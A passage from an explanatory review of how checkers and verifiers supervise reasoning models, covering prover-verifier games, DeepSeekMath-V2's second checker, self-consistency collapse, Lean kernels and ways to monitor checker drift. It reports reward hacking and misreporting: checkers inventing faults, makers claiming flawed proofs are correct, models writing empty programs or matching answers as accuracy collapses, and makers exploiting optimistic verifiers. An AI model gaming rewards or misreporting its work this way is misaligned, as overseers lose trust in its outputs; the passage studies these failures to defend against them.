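The method needs known answers during training, so it can't directly help with questions that nobody can mark. The game worked when the checker had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the maker's computing power. Training was unstable when the checker had a ten-thousandth, and a checker as large as the maker did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a maker can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker similar to itself. They also used only one, fairly easy, collection of problems.

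Kim and Lee tried to recover the lost accuracy by dividing the maker's job. They first trained a solver only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a small checker could verify, without changing the answer. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game. That version did not let the maker reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

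Training a maker and checker together can also go wrong when neither has an incentive to deceive. In *$V_1$* (2026), one model learns both to write programs and to score them, and tests determine which programs are correct for both tasks. If the checker trains on pairs of wrong programs, the maker may drift towards writing empty programs, because the checker earns a high reward for rejecting them. The researchers therefore train the checker only on pairs with at least one correct program. With this rule, the model wrote better programs than one trained only to write them.

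### A second checker for invented faults

A proof in ordinary prose has no final answer to compare, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a checker to read the whole argument. Mathematicians scored proofs that a model had written for competition problems, giving 1 if the proof was complete, 0.5 if it had minor gaps and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The checker learned to list a proof's faults and then predict the score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'.

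A checker could earn full marks under this reward by correctly giving a flawed proof 0, even if it invented the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore asked mathematicians to rate the checker's analyses as well, and used those ratings to train a second checker to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the first checker's reward by the second checker's rating, so that a right score based on invented faults earned nothing. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, although those ratings came from the second checker itself.

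The maker then trained on both kinds of verdict. It had to write a proof and an honest assessment of it. Without such training, it tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. If P is the checker's score for the proof, S is the maker's own score and M is the rating of its self-assessment, the reward is

0.76 × P + 0.24 × (1 − |S − P|) × M

The table assumes a well-supported assessment, with M equal to 1.

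| Checker's score for the proof | Maker's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The maker always gets more reward for reporting a fault than for hiding it, but it can't get much by writing bad proofs and reporting their faults. Its best strategy is to find and fix the faults before it finishes.

As the maker improved, its mistakes became harder for people to label. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human labels with an automatic procedure:

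1. The checker analyses each proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports faults, the second checker reviews it several times, and a majority decides whether the faults are real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault holds up, the proof gets full marks. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to mathematicians.

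Shao and colleagues write that these labels agreed well with expert judgment. But the second checker reviews only the faults that the first one reports, so it mainly guards against false rejects. Catching a fault that one analysis misses depends on running more analyses. If the first checker finds a fault in 10% of its analyses, and the analyses are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is about 0.1%. If it never finds that kind of fault, the procedure labels the proof as perfect and trains the next checker to accept similar ones.

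For the final tests, a single model wrote and checked the proofs. It started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians then marked the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The mathematicians' marks are good evidence that the model wasn't just satisfying its own checks, but they don't measure how much the second checker contributed, since it was only one part of a system that used a great deal of computation.

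Later systems have kept much of this design. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a proof checker with rewards from a second checker, which compares the first checker's analyses with experts' assessments. The system accepts a proof only if all eight of its checks do. If the checks are independent and each accepts a subtly flawed proof 70% of the time, all eight accept it only 6% of the time. But if each also wrongly rejects 5% of correct proofs, together they reject 34%. This strictness makes sense for choosing one proof to submit, but in training it would withhold rewards from many correct proofs.

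In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used three versions of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model to write, check and revise proofs, again entirely in ordinary language. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, enough for a gold medal.

### What ends the regress of checkers

A chain of checkers, each checking the one before it, can be short because each job is easier than the last. Finding a fault in a long proof means reading every step, while confirming a reported fault may mean reading only one. The chain can end once the job is easy enough for people to do reliably, or once a program can do it.

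The chain of checking ends with known answers in Kirchner and colleagues' work and with tests in *$V_1$*. DeepSeek's chain ends with mathematicians, who scored both the proofs and the analyses. A chain can also end with a proof kernel such as Lean's, which checks the individual steps without relying on anyone's opinion. Each of these can still be wrong. Reference answers contain errors, experts disagree, and a kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem.

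Gupta and Joshi review several studies in which the final check came from the model itself, with the maker's most common answer to each problem serving as the reference answer. This can help in short runs on small sets of problems, but longer runs often collapsed. In one, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose, because the maker had learned to produce answers that matched each other, whether or not they were correct.

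A small amount of outside evidence can prevent this. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems stopped the collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. A third study accepted the most common answer only if it also passed a proof check in Lean. For three models, training on these answers worked almost as well as training on the true ones (for example, an average of 35.40 versus 35.56 across nine benchmarks). Still, about 15% of the approved answers were wrong, even though a kernel verified the proofs.

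*LeanPRM* (2026) also uses Lean to supervise a checker, but this checker judges proofs written in ordinary language. A proof kernel can therefore help train a checker for work that nobody has formalized. The checker can still make mistakes, so a developer needs people to audit a sample of its verdicts.

### Keeping a repaired checker reliable

Even a well-repaired checker can become less accurate as the maker changes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that wrong credits from their weak medical judge rose by about the same amount for makers of three sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters. A developer who measured the judge's errors only at the start of the run would have underestimated them badly. The developer therefore has to draw the labelled sample from the maker's current outputs and renew it as training continues.

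Accuracy on a labelled sample is also a poor guide to how useful a checker will be in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify at marking answers, but makers trained with xVerify scored only 0.8 points higher.

An oracle outside the reward gives a more direct test. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a deliberately weakened checker supplied the reward for a 4-billion-parameter maker while an exact program scored every output, so the researchers could see at every step whether the two scores diverged. Faults that preserved the ranking of outputs did no harm, and the language-model judge in the experiment had only such faults. One checker that the paper calls optimistic lowered the true reward in every repeated run, and the maker exploited a second one even more.

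Few developers have an exact checker to spare, since they would normally use it for the reward. They can instead have people or a more expensive checker mark a random sample. With 200 outputs per checkpoint, the estimated share of correct outputs will usually be within about 7 percentage points of the true share. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, recommends scoring outputs with both the training checker and a panel that the maker has never trained against. If the developer later adds the panel's verdicts to the reward, the maker can learn to exploit those too, and the developer needs a new oracle.

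The developer also has to renew the adversarial probes, starting with outputs that the oracle rejects and the checker accepts.

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of what researchers should report about their checkers. The table gives the main items, with invented entries for a training run.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The checker's identity, version and settings | A named judge, its release date, and one criterion per request |
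| Both error rates on the maker's own outputs | False accepts rose from 2% to 9%, and false rejects fell from 12% to 7% |
| Results on adversarial probes | 4 false accepts in 100 for the worst class |
| Outputs without a valid verdict | 1.5% |
| The oracle's score beside the training reward | The reward rose by 0.35 and the oracle's score by 0.23 |
| Repeated runs and comparisons | Five seeds, two model families, and one run with random rewards |
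| The grader for the final benchmark | A different program, with its own version and settings |

In this example, J falls only from 0.86 to 0.84 during training, although the false-accept rate more than quadruples. Anyone who saw only J would think the checker had hardly changed. The oracle's score suggests that about a third of the apparent improvement wasn't real.

If a developer replaces the checker during a training run, rewards from before and after the change are not comparable. Scoring the same batch of outputs with both versions shows how much of any jump in reward comes from the new checker.
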